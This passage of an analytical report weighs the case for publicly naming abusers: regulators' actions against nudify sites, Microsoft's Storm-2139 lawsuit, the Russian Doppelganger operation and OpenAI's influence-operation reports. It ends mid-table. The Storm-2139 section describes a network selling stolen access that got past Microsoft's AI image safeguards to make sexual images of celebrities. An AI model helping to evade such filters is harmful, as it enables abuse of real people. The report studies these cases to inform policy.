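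Some services may also have been under pressure from more than one authority. San Francisco had been suing the owners of some of the world's most visited nudify sites for a year before eSafety sent its first warning, and a company facing that lawsuit might have left Australia partly because of it. Outsiders can't check this while eSafety withholds the names, and they may guess wrongly. Someone who knows about Ofcom's case could assume that eSafety's unnamed British company was Itai Tech, but nothing in eSafety's announcements connects the two.

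Comparing the site's traffic with that of similar sites Ofcom did not name would help most, as long as the figures came from countries where the site was still open. None of the three bodies has published such a comparison.

### Open justice, deterrence and warnings

Open justice is the principle that courts should work in public, so that people can judge whether officials bring sound cases and judges decide them fairly. It is a strong reason to name the people a government sues. San Francisco's approach mostly respects this principle, because anyone can follow the case and see who the known defendants are, but the public cannot check what Chiu's lawyers allege about a particular site.

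eSafety is a regulator and not a court, but people have a similar interest in checking its work, and its policy makes that much harder. A reporter can't test whether the services really block Australians or whether the new owner of the three relaunched services is independent of the old one. The claim about the seven most widely used services rests on eSafety's word.

Naming a company early can also be unfair to it. Ofcom says in its guidance that opening an investigation doesn't mean it has decided that anyone broke the law, but readers may miss the distinction. Ofcom was right about Itai Tech in the end, but if it had been wrong, the company's name would already have been in the news for six months.

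Deterrence is a weaker reason to name nudify services than it first appears. eSafety argued in September 2025 that its warning would deter other technology companies, though it had not named the recipient. Other operators can learn the size of the possible penalty without knowing who was warned. Publishing the name also damages the company's reputation, which matters most to a company with a good one. *Ofcom vows to name and shame platforms over online sexism* (Kleinman, 2025), published five days after the Itai Tech fine, describes Ofcom's plan to use such publicity against platforms. This might work on a social network that needs advertisers, but a nudify service could gain customers from it.

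Naming the people behind a service may deter them more, since many go to some trouble to hide. WormGPT's seller stopped selling it within about a day of Krebs's article about him. Chiu also values publicity. In *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), he told the Daily Journal that his office had achieved results by "shining a light on this very dark corner of the internet". It did so while keeping the sites' addresses out of its public documents.

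Parents and schools have a better reason to know the names, since a school can't block a site it hasn't identified. But published names would also reach pupils, and pupils made the images that led to eSafety's first warning. eSafety instead issued a general advisory for parents and schools and updated its guide to handling deepfake incidents in schools. This advice also covers services that no regulator has found yet. Regulators could meet schools' need without telling every pupil by sending the addresses privately to schools and the companies that filter their internet access.

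Naming nudify services is of limited help to victims, who usually can't tell which one to sue. Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, told the Los Angeles Times that the images carry no marks linking them to the site that made them.

### Naming a site without a usable link

When the BBC reported the British fine, it named Itai Tech but not its site. Ofcom could probably have done the same, since section 149 requires it to identify the person responsible and it knew that was Itai Tech. Leaving out the site's name is harder when a regulator doesn't know who runs the site. Ofcom then often refers to "the provider of" the site, which puts the site's name in the case title. San Francisco avoided this by calling its unknown defendants "Doe".

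Another option is to defang the address. When Ofcom (2026) announced a fine against a pornography site in September 2026, it wrote the site's address with "[dot]", although it had printed the same address normally the previous November. The change may not be a policy, because Ofcom had put another pornography site's full address on the cover of a *Confirmation Decision* (2026) issued weeks earlier. Neither case involved a nudify service, so they don't show how Ofcom would write a nudify service's address now.

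Defanging a web address only prevents accidental clicks. Many online services use their web address as their brand, so printing the name gives a customer nearly everything needed to find the site. Leaving out the name, as the BBC did, offers much better protection.

eSafety kept its policy in 2026 but changed its explanation. In May it was still worried about promoting the service. In June eSafety said it wanted to avoid "inadvertently alerting potential offenders", which puts the emphasis on what readers might do rather than on what the company might gain. It was still withholding names in November, when it added another unnamed service to its register without saying whether it was a nudify service.

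San Francisco's policy on addresses appears unchanged, but Chiu's office has also made demands of well-known companies. In July, Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026) reported that the office had demanded the apps' removal. As with Indicator's reporting on Meta's advertisements, naming Apple and Google puts pressure on them without promoting a particular app.

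eSafety may soon have to apply its policy to many more services. By December 2026 it had gained the power to issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites used mainly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. A notice has to tell its recipient which service to block, but eSafety could keep the name out of its public announcement. If it does, Australians will have no easy way to check whether it has blocked the right sites.

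## Microsoft's public naming of the people behind an AI abuse network

The regulators who acted against nudify services mostly named companies. In February 2025 Microsoft named four individuals, apparently living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and accused them of helping to run a network it calls Storm-2139, which sold stolen access to AI image generators. The network's users made thousands of abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. No court had ruled on the accusations when Microsoft published them.

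### How the lawsuit came to name four people

In July 2024, Microsoft staff found that someone was using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. They cancelled the code, but more stolen codes soon turned up on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 feature on the case.

Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, calling each of them "John Doe" because it didn't know who they were. It filed the complaint under seal, which kept it from the public, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The secrecy presumably stopped the defendants from moving their website before Microsoft could seize it. The seizure diverted the site's traffic to Microsoft's investigators, according to a spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service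 scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft demand evidence earlier than a lawsuit normally allows.

The court unsealed the filings on 10 January 2025. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, announced the case that day in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, without naming any person or tool. He expected the seized website to help the company find out who ran the operation and how they made money from it. On 27 February, ten weeks after the first complaint, Microsoft filed an amended one with the four names.

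Microsoft's accompanying announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, which providers adapted and supplied to customers, often at several price levels. Users made the images.

Microsoft did not apply these labels consistently. It called all four people "primary developers", but its chart shows one as a creator and the other three as providers. It also described users as people who made prohibited images, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) lists seven users and says three of them did not appear to have made any.

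### What Microsoft published and withheld

| Information | What Microsoft did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Four alleged developers | Published their names, aliases and countries | To stop them, dismantle the operation and deter others |
| Two suspects in the United States | Published only their states, Illinois and Florida | To avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations |
| An alleged provider in Austria | Published an alias and the country | It was uncertain of the true names of the remaining defendants |
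| Seven users | Published aliases for four and apparent countries for three | The same |
| The celebrities | Withheld their names | To protect their privacy |
| The images and the prompts that produced them | Withheld them | To prevent further circulation |

Microsoft withheld the celebrities' names and the images, and readers could understand the case without them. It privately notified the victims it knew about. Publishing the prompts would have shown other people what to type. Microsoft was a little less strict about methods in its May feature, which described some of the ways users had got around its filters, though it added that it had since blocked them.

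The reason for protecting the American suspects is harder to reconcile with the rest of the announcement. Microsoft dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect, while keeping the right to sue again, because a civil case might complicate a criminal one. But it named the man in Britain while it was still preparing to refer people to police abroad. If publicity might disrupt an American investigation, for example by prompting a suspect to delete files, it might also disrupt a British one. Microsoft may have thought an American prosecution much more likely than any other.

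Microsoft's screenshots revealed more than its text. One showed a LinkedIn profile that the company attributed to one of the four, with a button to message its owner. Another showed a tip that named a site said to sell stolen access. A third showed the email address of someone who had informed on a member of the network, which could have exposed the informant to revenge.

The amended complaint also gives the web addresses of some of the tools. A judge needs an address to order a site seized, but the public doesn't need it. San Francisco's lawyers left such details blank in the public version of their complaint against nudify sites, and Microsoft could have done the same.

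### How people in the network reacted

Nearly everything known about the reaction comes from Microsoft, which chose the messages it published. After the unsealing, people on the network's channels speculated about who the John Does were. One posted what he believed was a developer's real name, and another added a link to a LinkedIn profile.

Others wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes one who told them that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything" and directed them to a different group. The sender also claimed that the group's service had more than 3,500 users. A shorter email told the lawyers to look for a particular man.

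Some members doxed the lawyers, posting their names, personal information and some photographs to expose them to harassment. Microsoft (2025) later added that they had also doxed investigators.

The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* said the doxing backfired, because suspected members then emailed the lawyers accusing one another. Microsoft also attributes the emails to the doxing. That explanation may be too simple, because the forum post about the lawyers mentioned contact details taken from the court documents, where an informer could have found them without the forum.

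Lawyers can't easily avoid this exposure, because anyone who sues hostile strangers has to tell them whom to contact, and that person can become a target. In a later case against other unknown defendants, Microsoft published a notice telling them to send any answer to its lawyer, and it included the lawyer's name and office address. Microsoft's lawyers at least had the support of a large client, which not every researcher has when facing retaliation from a platform or a government.

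### Did the naming deter anyone?

Microsoft argued that the reaction showed "a powerful deterrent impact" on the network's members, but the reaction it described came before the naming. One of the emails is dated 11 January, the day after the unsealing and almost seven weeks before Microsoft published the four names. At most, these messages show the effect of a lawsuit against unnamed people and the loss of a website.

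The messages are also weak evidence that anyone stopped. People may blame one another out of fear, but a seller also benefits if Microsoft goes after a competitor. In its May feature, Microsoft reported that the naming had led to more chatter and more evidence, but gave no examples. By October it reported that some users had gone silent. They may have given up or moved to a channel Microsoft wasn't reading, since its announcement had just shown them that it was reading the old ones.

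Microsoft has published firmer evidence about some of its other cases. In 2023 it began seizing domains used with illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool common in ransomware attacks, and then sent hosting companies more than 238,000 takedown notices. The average number of servers controlling the attacks fell by 68%, and their average life fell from 49 days to 18. The number of servers began to rise again in March 2025, with a sharp increase in China. In another case, after Microsoft acted against the bulk creation of fraudulent accounts, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups that it or its partners later judged abusive.

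Neither result is much evidence of the effect of naming people, but both show that Microsoft can count abuse before and after it acts. For Storm-2139, it could count how many stolen codes people used each week to make prohibited images. A fall that began in January would suggest that the lawsuit and the seizure reduced abuse, and a further fall after 27 February would be some evidence that naming people did too. Microsoft would still have to allow for the effects of cancelling stolen codes and improving its filters during the same period. Its October account includes no such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the trade in stolen access shrank.

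There also seems to be no public sign that any of the four people has faced a penalty beyond the publicity. In March 2025 Microsoft sent extensive criminal referrals to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. Its October account mentions no arrests or charges, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the lawsuit, shows no outcome. Police may still be investigating, and a sealed case would not be public.

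In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security writer Schneier (2025) welcomed the lawsuit but doubted from the start that it would matter much. One of his readers asked whether Microsoft was hiding its own mistakes. That is a reasonable question for any company in this position. People had got past Microsoft's safeguards thousands of times, and attention to foreign criminals is less embarrassing for the company than attention to its filters.

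### Naming people before a court has ruled

The best argument for naming individuals is that they can't replace their names as easily as a website. WormGPT's seller, for example, quit soon after Krebs named him. The threat of being named probably works best on people who have a career to protect and live where the police might act, and is likely to work less well on someone whose government has no interest in the case.

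Unlike a blog post or a threat report, a lawsuit also gives the accused a formal way to answer. When Google sued two alleged operators of a network of hijacked computers, they missed the deadline to respond and lost by default. According to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*, the judge set that default aside after the two men argued that Google had not properly served them and that they had a real defence. They later lost after failing to cooperate with demands for evidence.

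This protection depends on the accused appearing in court. A student in Iran or Vietnam would have to find an American lawyer to contest the claims, and may reasonably decide not to. Microsoft could then win unopposed. The judge's approval of the seizure in December doesn't settle whether the accusations are true, because it came before the defendants had any say.

An earlier court order of this kind knocked millions of websites offline. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft had persuaded a Nevada court to give it control of nearly two dozen domains belonging to an internet company whose services criminals were abusing. If Microsoft wrongly accuses someone of making sexual images of celebrities, the harm could be harder to undo, because a company can restore a website within days but the search results about that person may never go away.

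The Storm-2139 case carries a real risk of mistaken identity because some of the evidence came from people with a motive to lie. The tips Microsoft published pointed to at least two of the four people it later named, and the company credits informers with helping its investigation. Microsoft also had the seized website's traffic and early access to evidence, so it may have confirmed every tip independently. But the part of the amended complaint that introduces the defendants doesn't explain how Microsoft matched online aliases to legal names. Bellingcat did show readers the company records behind its accusations about Clothoff, but it still named a businessman who says the site used his company's name without permission.

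Vigilantes make any such mistake worse. Forum users were looking for one developer's real name before Microsoft published it, and other people may share that name. Including a profile picture or an employer helps readers avoid harassing the wrong person, but it also makes the developer easier to harass. Either way, strangers punish someone without a judge having decided how severe the punishment should be.

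Naming can also give a seller useful notoriety. Microsoft printed each person's alias, the name customers know, beside his legal name. This told customers that the person behind the alias could get past a major AI company's safeguards. After WormGPT closed, other sellers used its name to attract customers for years. Nothing suggests that this has happened with the Storm-2139 aliases, but Microsoft could have left them out of its announcement without weakening its case.

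Microsoft doesn't need names to disrupt a network. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that Microsoft's malware lawsuits start from the domains and internet addresses that criminals use. In May 2026 the company sued four John Does, accusing them of helping criminals disguise malware as legitimate software. According to Internet Cases' *Computer Crime*, the court ordered a registrar to block access to their domain even though no one had named them. The seizure in the Storm-2139 case worked the same way. In that case, Microsoft could also have given the four names to police privately.

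Prosecutors also name people, but usually once they are ready to prove a crime. Offenhartz (2026) reported in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* that federal prosecutors had charged two men, with no known link to Storm-2139, over AI-made nude videos and photos of female celebrities. The Justice Department announced the charges on the day of the arrests. Prosecutors used a law that Congress did not pass until April 2025, two months after Microsoft published the names. A defendant in custody gets a lawyer and, if the case goes to trial, a verdict, but the four people Microsoft named may get neither.

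For that reason, the case for naming them was weaker than the case for suing them. Microsoft had some reason to name them in the lawsuit, because a court can't easily bind people it hasn't identified. It had less reason to name them in a press announcement, and news outlets had even less. CyberScoop, The Record and Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* all printed the four names and aliases. Their readers would have learned as much about the scheme from the defendants' countries and the accusations, and anyone who needed the names could still have found them in the court file.

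## Doppelganger, an influence operation that profited from being exposed

The firm behind Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation that copies the websites of Western newspapers, collected the articles that exposed the operation and presented them to its client, the Kremlin, as proof of success. Microsoft, by contrast, expected publicity to frighten the people it named.

### How Doppelganger worked

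Doppelganger's operators copied news sites such as Der Spiegel and the Washington Post and put the copies at similar addresses with different endings. On each copy, they planted one story that served Russia's interests and left the other links pointing to the real newspaper. They then posted comments and bought advertisements on social media to attract readers. Thomas Rid, who had already warned against hyping disinformation, described the method in the Lawfare podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

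The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations firm with just over 100 employees, ran the operation with another contractor. SDA worked for the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. According to Dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a senior administration official held the first planning meeting in April 2022, and by the end of June the campaign was running in Germany, Italy and Britain. Outsiders exposed it almost immediately. The European Union sanctioned SDA in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain that October.

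Most of what is known about the firm comes from leaks. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of its files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the news site Delfi Estonia. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) judged the files authentic because their metadata and contents matched what independent investigators had already found. Rid noticed that information about American targets seemed to be missing, and speculated that an American intelligence agency might be the source. Whoever leaked the files may have chosen them to create a particular impression of the firm.

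AI played little part at first. Rid found only one reference to it in the files, a June 2023 memo telling staff to use ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons in the style of painters such as Monet and Kandinsky. People seem to have posted the comments by hand, since the time between each post and its screenshot varied as it would for a human worker. The US Justice Department nevertheless emphasised AI when it announced its action against the campaign.

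SDA's plans for 2026 rely on AI much more. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a second leak, which includes a project called "AI News" to make hundreds of videos for French social media, and an AI-driven knowledge base aimed at Germany that already held more than 200,000 pages. A Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review reports that the firm wants to use reference sites and fake think tanks to influence what AI chatbots tell people about politics.

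### What the firm counted as success

SDA set its staff quotas. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that one project aimed at Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. The firm claimed to have posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That would be about 280,000 a day from a firm whose records mention eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Bots could post that many, but a contractor has a reason to inflate the number. Laine and Morozova reported it as the firm's claim, but Finabel (2025), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, later stated it as fact.

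SDA also measured its success by opinion polls. It would consider its German project a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany polled at 20%, and it set the same target for the National Rally in France. After far-right parties gained seats in the 2024 European elections, SDA declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". Voters had many other reasons to support those parties, so the result is almost no evidence of the campaign's effect. SDA admitted in its analysis that a far-right victory might not help Russia, since Italy's prime minister strongly supported Ukraine.

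Press coverage was easier to collect than evidence of influence. SDA put its monitoring team in charge of Doppelganger in June 2023, according to Bouchaud and colleagues, and by September the team was gathering foreign articles about the campaign for a report on the firm's work. Rid found a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports. Staff translated extracts from the coverage into Russian and sometimes redrew the newspapers' logos in Russian. In some documents, the firm boasted about being exposed before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentioned the name Doppelganger, which Western investigators had given the campaign.

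The firm used fact-checks in a similar way. For one internal study, staff took Meta's figures for posts containing misinformation in Europe and tried to estimate how many were SDA's work. Meta hadn't published that number, so they chose one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, went through everything it had posted from January to September 2023, and calculated the percentage that concerned SDA's material. They concluded that the campaign had succeeded in France and Germany, and recommended expanding it in Italy and Spain.

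This calculation can't show what the firm wanted it to, because fact-checkers don't pick false posts at random. A fake that interests them will take up a larger share of their work than of what people see. A fact-checker who covered every Doppelganger story would have made the campaign look bigger even if no more people believed the stories. The staff may also have read the coverage to learn which of their methods investigators had discovered.

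The habit continued after the 2024 leak. In the files from 2026, a report on an operation that left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris ends with a long list of news articles. Khodorkovsky's translation in *Who Put Pig Heads Outside Paris Mosques?* includes CNN, Reuters and newspapers as far away as Singapore and South Korea. Reporters could hardly have ignored an attack on places of worship, so advice to cover small operations quietly would not have helped here. Other reports, on false stories about the leaders of Ukraine and Armenia, give special attention to articles debunking those stories and to how many people the articles reached, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

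A folder of clippings does not prove that the firm caused the coverage. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder prepared for the Presidential Administration that contained reposts and debunks of a false story about corruption in Ukraine. American politicians had repeated the story, and Lyndell attributes it to Doppelganger. But the English version appeared on a website founded by a man whom gnidaproject identifies as a key contractor for a different Russian group, Storm-1516. The two groups may have worked together, or SDA may have claimed someone else's success. Rid had already decided from the earlier files that he could not accept the firm's boasts as evidence that it had done anything.

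### Did Western coverage help the firm?

In a 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, Rid argued that Doppelganger's biggest boost came from "the West's own anxious coverage of the project". He told Jurecic and colleagues that SDA's most important audience was the Kremlin, which was paying for the work. The campaign's engagement figures were unimpressive, but articles describing it as a dangerous Russian weapon gave the firm something better to show.

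Rid compares SDA with two Russian operations during the 2016 American election. Military intelligence stole and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign. Even if nobody had identified the hackers, they could have pointed to weeks of news coverage of the emails. The Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts, would have had little to show if nobody had exposed it, and Rid puts SDA in the same position. He still thinks such operations should be exposed, because too little exposure also helps the people running them.

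The files show that SDA used the coverage to sell itself, but they are less clear about whether the Kremlin paid more because of it. Many documents lack a date or an addressee, and Rid had to infer that some were meant for the firm's funders. He reports no budget increase after a wave of articles. The Kremlin might have kept paying anyway, since the war gave it a strong reason to fund anything that might weaken Western support for Ukraine.

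Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), two researchers at Lund University, reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They used more than 3,000 leaked documents to study the firm's internal communication, methods, funding and aims, and to assess its capabilities. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelganger's impact. They also found that countermeasures had not had the intended effect and that SDA had used them to strengthen its position. The study also covers the firm's tactics other than cloning newspapers.

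onepercentrule, in *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, quotes the study's description of the firm's outlook, in which being "factchecked, debunked, denounced, is success". So is being repeated by politicians. If praise, repetition and refutation all count as success, the measure can't tell anyone whether the campaign worked. That makes it useless to a client who wants to change German opinion, but very useful to a contractor who wants the project to continue.

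Rid and the Lund researchers agree on the main point, but they worked from the same leak, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent investigations would be. They differ more on how to respond. Rid thinks taking away an operation's websites and accounts works, and he praised the Justice Department for doing so. Pamment and Tsurtsumia are more sceptical about what countermeasures had achieved by 2025. They also criticise the researchers and officials who fight foreign influence operations. The Swedish government agency that published their study noted that it did not necessarily share all their suggestions.

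Newspaper articles about Doppelganger had made SDA look formidable to its client, the Kremlin, but the 2024 leak made it look careless or even disloyal. After the leak, a Kremlin official who oversaw SDA drew up questions for the men in charge, asking why one of them had taken notes at closed meetings and whether they worked for foreign intelligence services. By June 2025, someone was reporting to the official on the movements of SDA's head, and staff were physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones in office laptops. SDA still kept the Kremlin's business, according to the files from 2025 and 2026.

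### What exposure cost each side

Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), writing for the research group EU DisinfoLab, assessed two years of efforts to stop Doppelganger. They found that takedowns and sanctions had slowed the production of content and the spread of new websites, but described the results as "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". The operators found ways round each measure and sometimes responded by creating more addresses and advertisements. Each exposure required staff time and legal fees from those working against the operation, and could put researchers at risk. They give no totals for either side, so this comparison is a judgement.

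Taking over a web address that imitates a newspaper's can take much longer than registering a new one. Süddeutsche Zeitung needed from September to November 2022 to win control of one such address, and Le Parisien recovered another in February 2024. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) reports that in May 2025 someone registered a new imitation of Le Parisien's address and, seven seconds later, one of the magazine Le Point's. Miguel and colleagues still think the most effective response to impersonation is to go to the registries that control web addresses. A newspaper can do that without telling its readers what the fake article said.

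The advertising figures are the best evidence of Doppelganger's own reach. Bouchaud and colleagues had 480 screenshots that SDA's staff took of their Facebook advertising accounts in 2022. For later advertisements they knew the reach but not the clicks or the cost, so they assumed that clicks and cost had stayed the same relative to reach.

| | May to July 2022 | August 2023 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
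| Basis | SDA's screenshots | Estimate from over 8,000 advertisements |
| Clicks | At least 74,000 | 123,000 or 192,000 |
| Payments to Meta | At least $48,000 | About $331,000 |

The report gives the lower estimate of clicks in its summary and the higher one in its main text. The later advertisements averaged between 15 and 24 clicks each, and a click doesn't mean that the reader believed the article. But at the 2022 price, $331,000 would have paid for roughly 100 million showings, though many could have been to the same person. Some of the later advertisements carried only an image, so people could see the message without clicking. Five advertisements in January 2024 reached more than 180,000 people in France. Doppelganger therefore had a sizeable audience before any journalist wrote about it, though there is little sign that it changed many minds.

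By the same estimates, payments to Meta rose from about $26,000 a month in late 2023 to about $32,000 a month between April and July 2024, after the United States had sanctioned the firm, though some of that rise could reflect better detection. These figures are a good reason to publicise such a campaign, because they show that Meta took money for a sanctioned firm's advertisements, which private complaints had evidently not prevented.

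SDA's own minutes suggest that countermeasures eventually hurt the firm. At a meeting in June 2024, staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using pictures without links and less political material, and noted that videos of cats were doing well. The researchers' estimates list no payments after July, although their collection of advertisements runs to October, so the advertising may have stopped soon after the meeting. This fits Rid's view that taking away an operation's tools works better than raising the alarm. It also counts against the idea that every countermeasure helped the firm.

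Doppelganger was still running more than two years later, despite publicity and punishment. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for SDA, including writers and translators. That October Alethea, a company that sells protection against such campaigns, found more than 50 fake personas on X and over 1,000 accounts promoting their posts before elections in the United States and Israel.

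### How an operation gains from seeming powerful

An influence operation can benefit from a frightening reputation even if its posts persuade nobody, most simply by making money from a client who believes the reputation. According to Dekoder, SDA's founder wrote in a report to the Kremlin that Doppelganger had become the only way to influence Western opinion without the stigma of being labelled "Russian propaganda". Meanwhile, his staff were collecting articles that called it Russian propaganda. Lyndell judged that the team had "more failures than successes".

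The client may also value the reputation for its own sake. According to a message in the 2026 leak, one aim of Russia's influence campaigns is to help it "maintain the image of a superpower", and the more campaigns Russia joins, the stronger that image becomes. A Western headline about Russia's hidden power serves that aim whether or not the operation changed any votes.

Rid also argues that Western fear of influence operations is part of the reason Chinese, Iranian and competing Russian groups have started running them, which he calls a feedback loop. This is plausible, but those governments have other reasons to want influence abroad, and the leaked files concern only one contractor.

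Exposing a campaign also affects readers. Experiments by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch and by Hoes suggest that coverage of disinformation can make readers overestimate the danger and doubt true information as well as false. Coverage of a campaign that clones newspapers may be especially likely to have this effect, because readers learn that a page that looks like a trusted newspaper may be a forgery. The experiments do not establish whether such warnings also make people doubt an election result.

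Even a small effect can matter when the audience is large. In an invented example, 150,000 people click on a cloned article, and one in 100 of them, or 1,500 people, changes their mind about Ukraine. Three million people then read alarming coverage of the campaign, and one in 1,000 stops trusting a real newspaper. That is 3,000 people, twice as many as the fakes persuaded. If the coverage were calmer or reached fewer people, it could do less harm than the campaign. An author can't know these rates in advance, but can usually find out how many people saw the fakes.

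### What a report on such an operation should include

The headline number should describe real people's behaviour. Alethea estimated that the accounts it found in October 2026 produced at least 150,000 reposts in three days. About 38,000 were still visible on 10 October because X had suspended many of the accounts. The original posts had drawn little authentic engagement. The report's opening pages include all of this, but a reporter or a contractor in Moscow could quote the 150,000 alone. "Three-quarters of the reposts are already gone" would be just as accurate and much less useful to SDA. OpenAI's threat reports use the breakout scale for a similar purpose.

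Authors should treat an operator's own figures as advertising. SDA's claim of 33.9 million comments can appear in an article about how SDA flattered itself, with a note on how few people it seems to have employed to write them, but should not be used as a measure of Russian influence.

Evidence of failure belongs beside the claim it qualifies, because SDA's staff cut articles into extracts, which would lose a caveat twenty paragraphs down. Complaints about blocked advertisements and a suspicious client are also worth reporting, since they are hard to turn into a sales pitch. But careful wording solves only part of the problem, because every article made the firm's list of 163 press reports longer, whatever it said about the campaign.

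Rid would choose the audience as well as the wording. He would leave some operations to specialists and the platforms that can remove them, and save national news coverage for those that pose a serious risk to somebody. EU DisinfoLab (2026) did something similar. It published a report for people who work against disinformation, but gave only professionals in the field access to additional supporting material. This lets specialists use the evidence without attracting more news coverage, but ordinary readers have to trust them.

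Most reports don't need to reproduce a fake. Readers can protect themselves from a cloned newspaper site by checking the web address, and an author can explain that with an invented example. If a picture is necessary, a crop showing the false address is more useful than the whole article. Once a fake has spread widely, however, people who have seen it need a correction. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* concerns a false story that gained millions of views before leaked files linked it to SDA. A correction to that story has to identify the claim, but it can do so in a sentence, without showing the video.

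DisinfoWatch's *14 Canadians Interviewed for Russia’s Doppelgänger Propaganda Network* (2026) describes how Doppelganger repackaged interviews with academics, activists and political figures, some of whom did not know who was using them. An author who names these people should say what each knew, or that this is unknown. Otherwise the report may damage the reputations of people the operators deceived.

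## How OpenAI reports influence operations

OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, on state-affiliated groups that had misused its models, and its first report on covert influence operations that May. The May report covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and none scored higher than 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 such operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

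Until early 2026, most of OpenAI's reports covered influence operations alongside scams, hacking and spying. One example of the spying, described in Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), was a Chinese surveillance project whose operators claimed to send security services live reports on protests in the West. Since June 2026, OpenAI has published shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. Covering fewer operations leaves room for more evidence on each, but it also gives an operation its own headline.

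### How OpenAI builds a case study

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI divided each of its case studies on influence operations into four parts: the actor, the actor's behaviour, the "completions" (what ChatGPT produced) and the impact.

An investigation may begin with a tip. One case in that report, about a ChatGPT user who wrote articles on African politics, began with a lead from Meta. Investigators then search other platforms for text that matches what ChatGPT generated. In this case, they found the user's articles on African news sites, many under the name of a scholar with a supposed doctorate from a Norwegian university. They found no record of him in Norwegian research and library catalogues, a search any reader can repeat.

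Sometimes an operation's posts don't come from ChatGPT. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to polish a status report on a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The status report mentioned an unusual hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators then found on X and two other sites.

OpenAI usually names only a country when it attributes an operation. It relies on the language of the prompts, the hours when people worked, the vocabulary they used and their attempts to hide their location. It wrote that the accounts in its August 2026 report "very likely" originated in Russia, and that those in its June report "likely" originated in China, without giving a probability for either phrase. A prompt in Russian doesn't show who paid for a campaign, although a published post that matches a ChatGPT draft does connect the account to the campaign.

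Other writers may suggest a more specific attribution than OpenAI made. OpenAI's October 2026 report described a Russian operation in Latin America, which it nicknamed "Dark Clark". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted that OpenAI had not attributed it to any Russian agency. OpenAI did mention that the operators often asked about a successor to the Wagner mercenary group. A day later, the title of Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) named Wagner's late leader and went on to mention Russia's foreign intelligence service. Lautman called the links "possible", but many people read only the headline.

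OpenAI bans the accounts it identifies, and in October it also passed information to the authorities. A ban takes away only one of an operation's tools. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead without it. The operators of "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, returned after OpenAI exposed them in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) cites a finding by VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, that the operation used far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have cut back because of the publicity or because they lost their accounts. They also began using other companies' tools to make videos.

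### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of most operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how many platforms and communities their content reaches, and by who spreads it beyond them. Its designer, Ben Nimmo, later became an investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | What puts an operation there | An example from OpenAI's reports |
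|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs |
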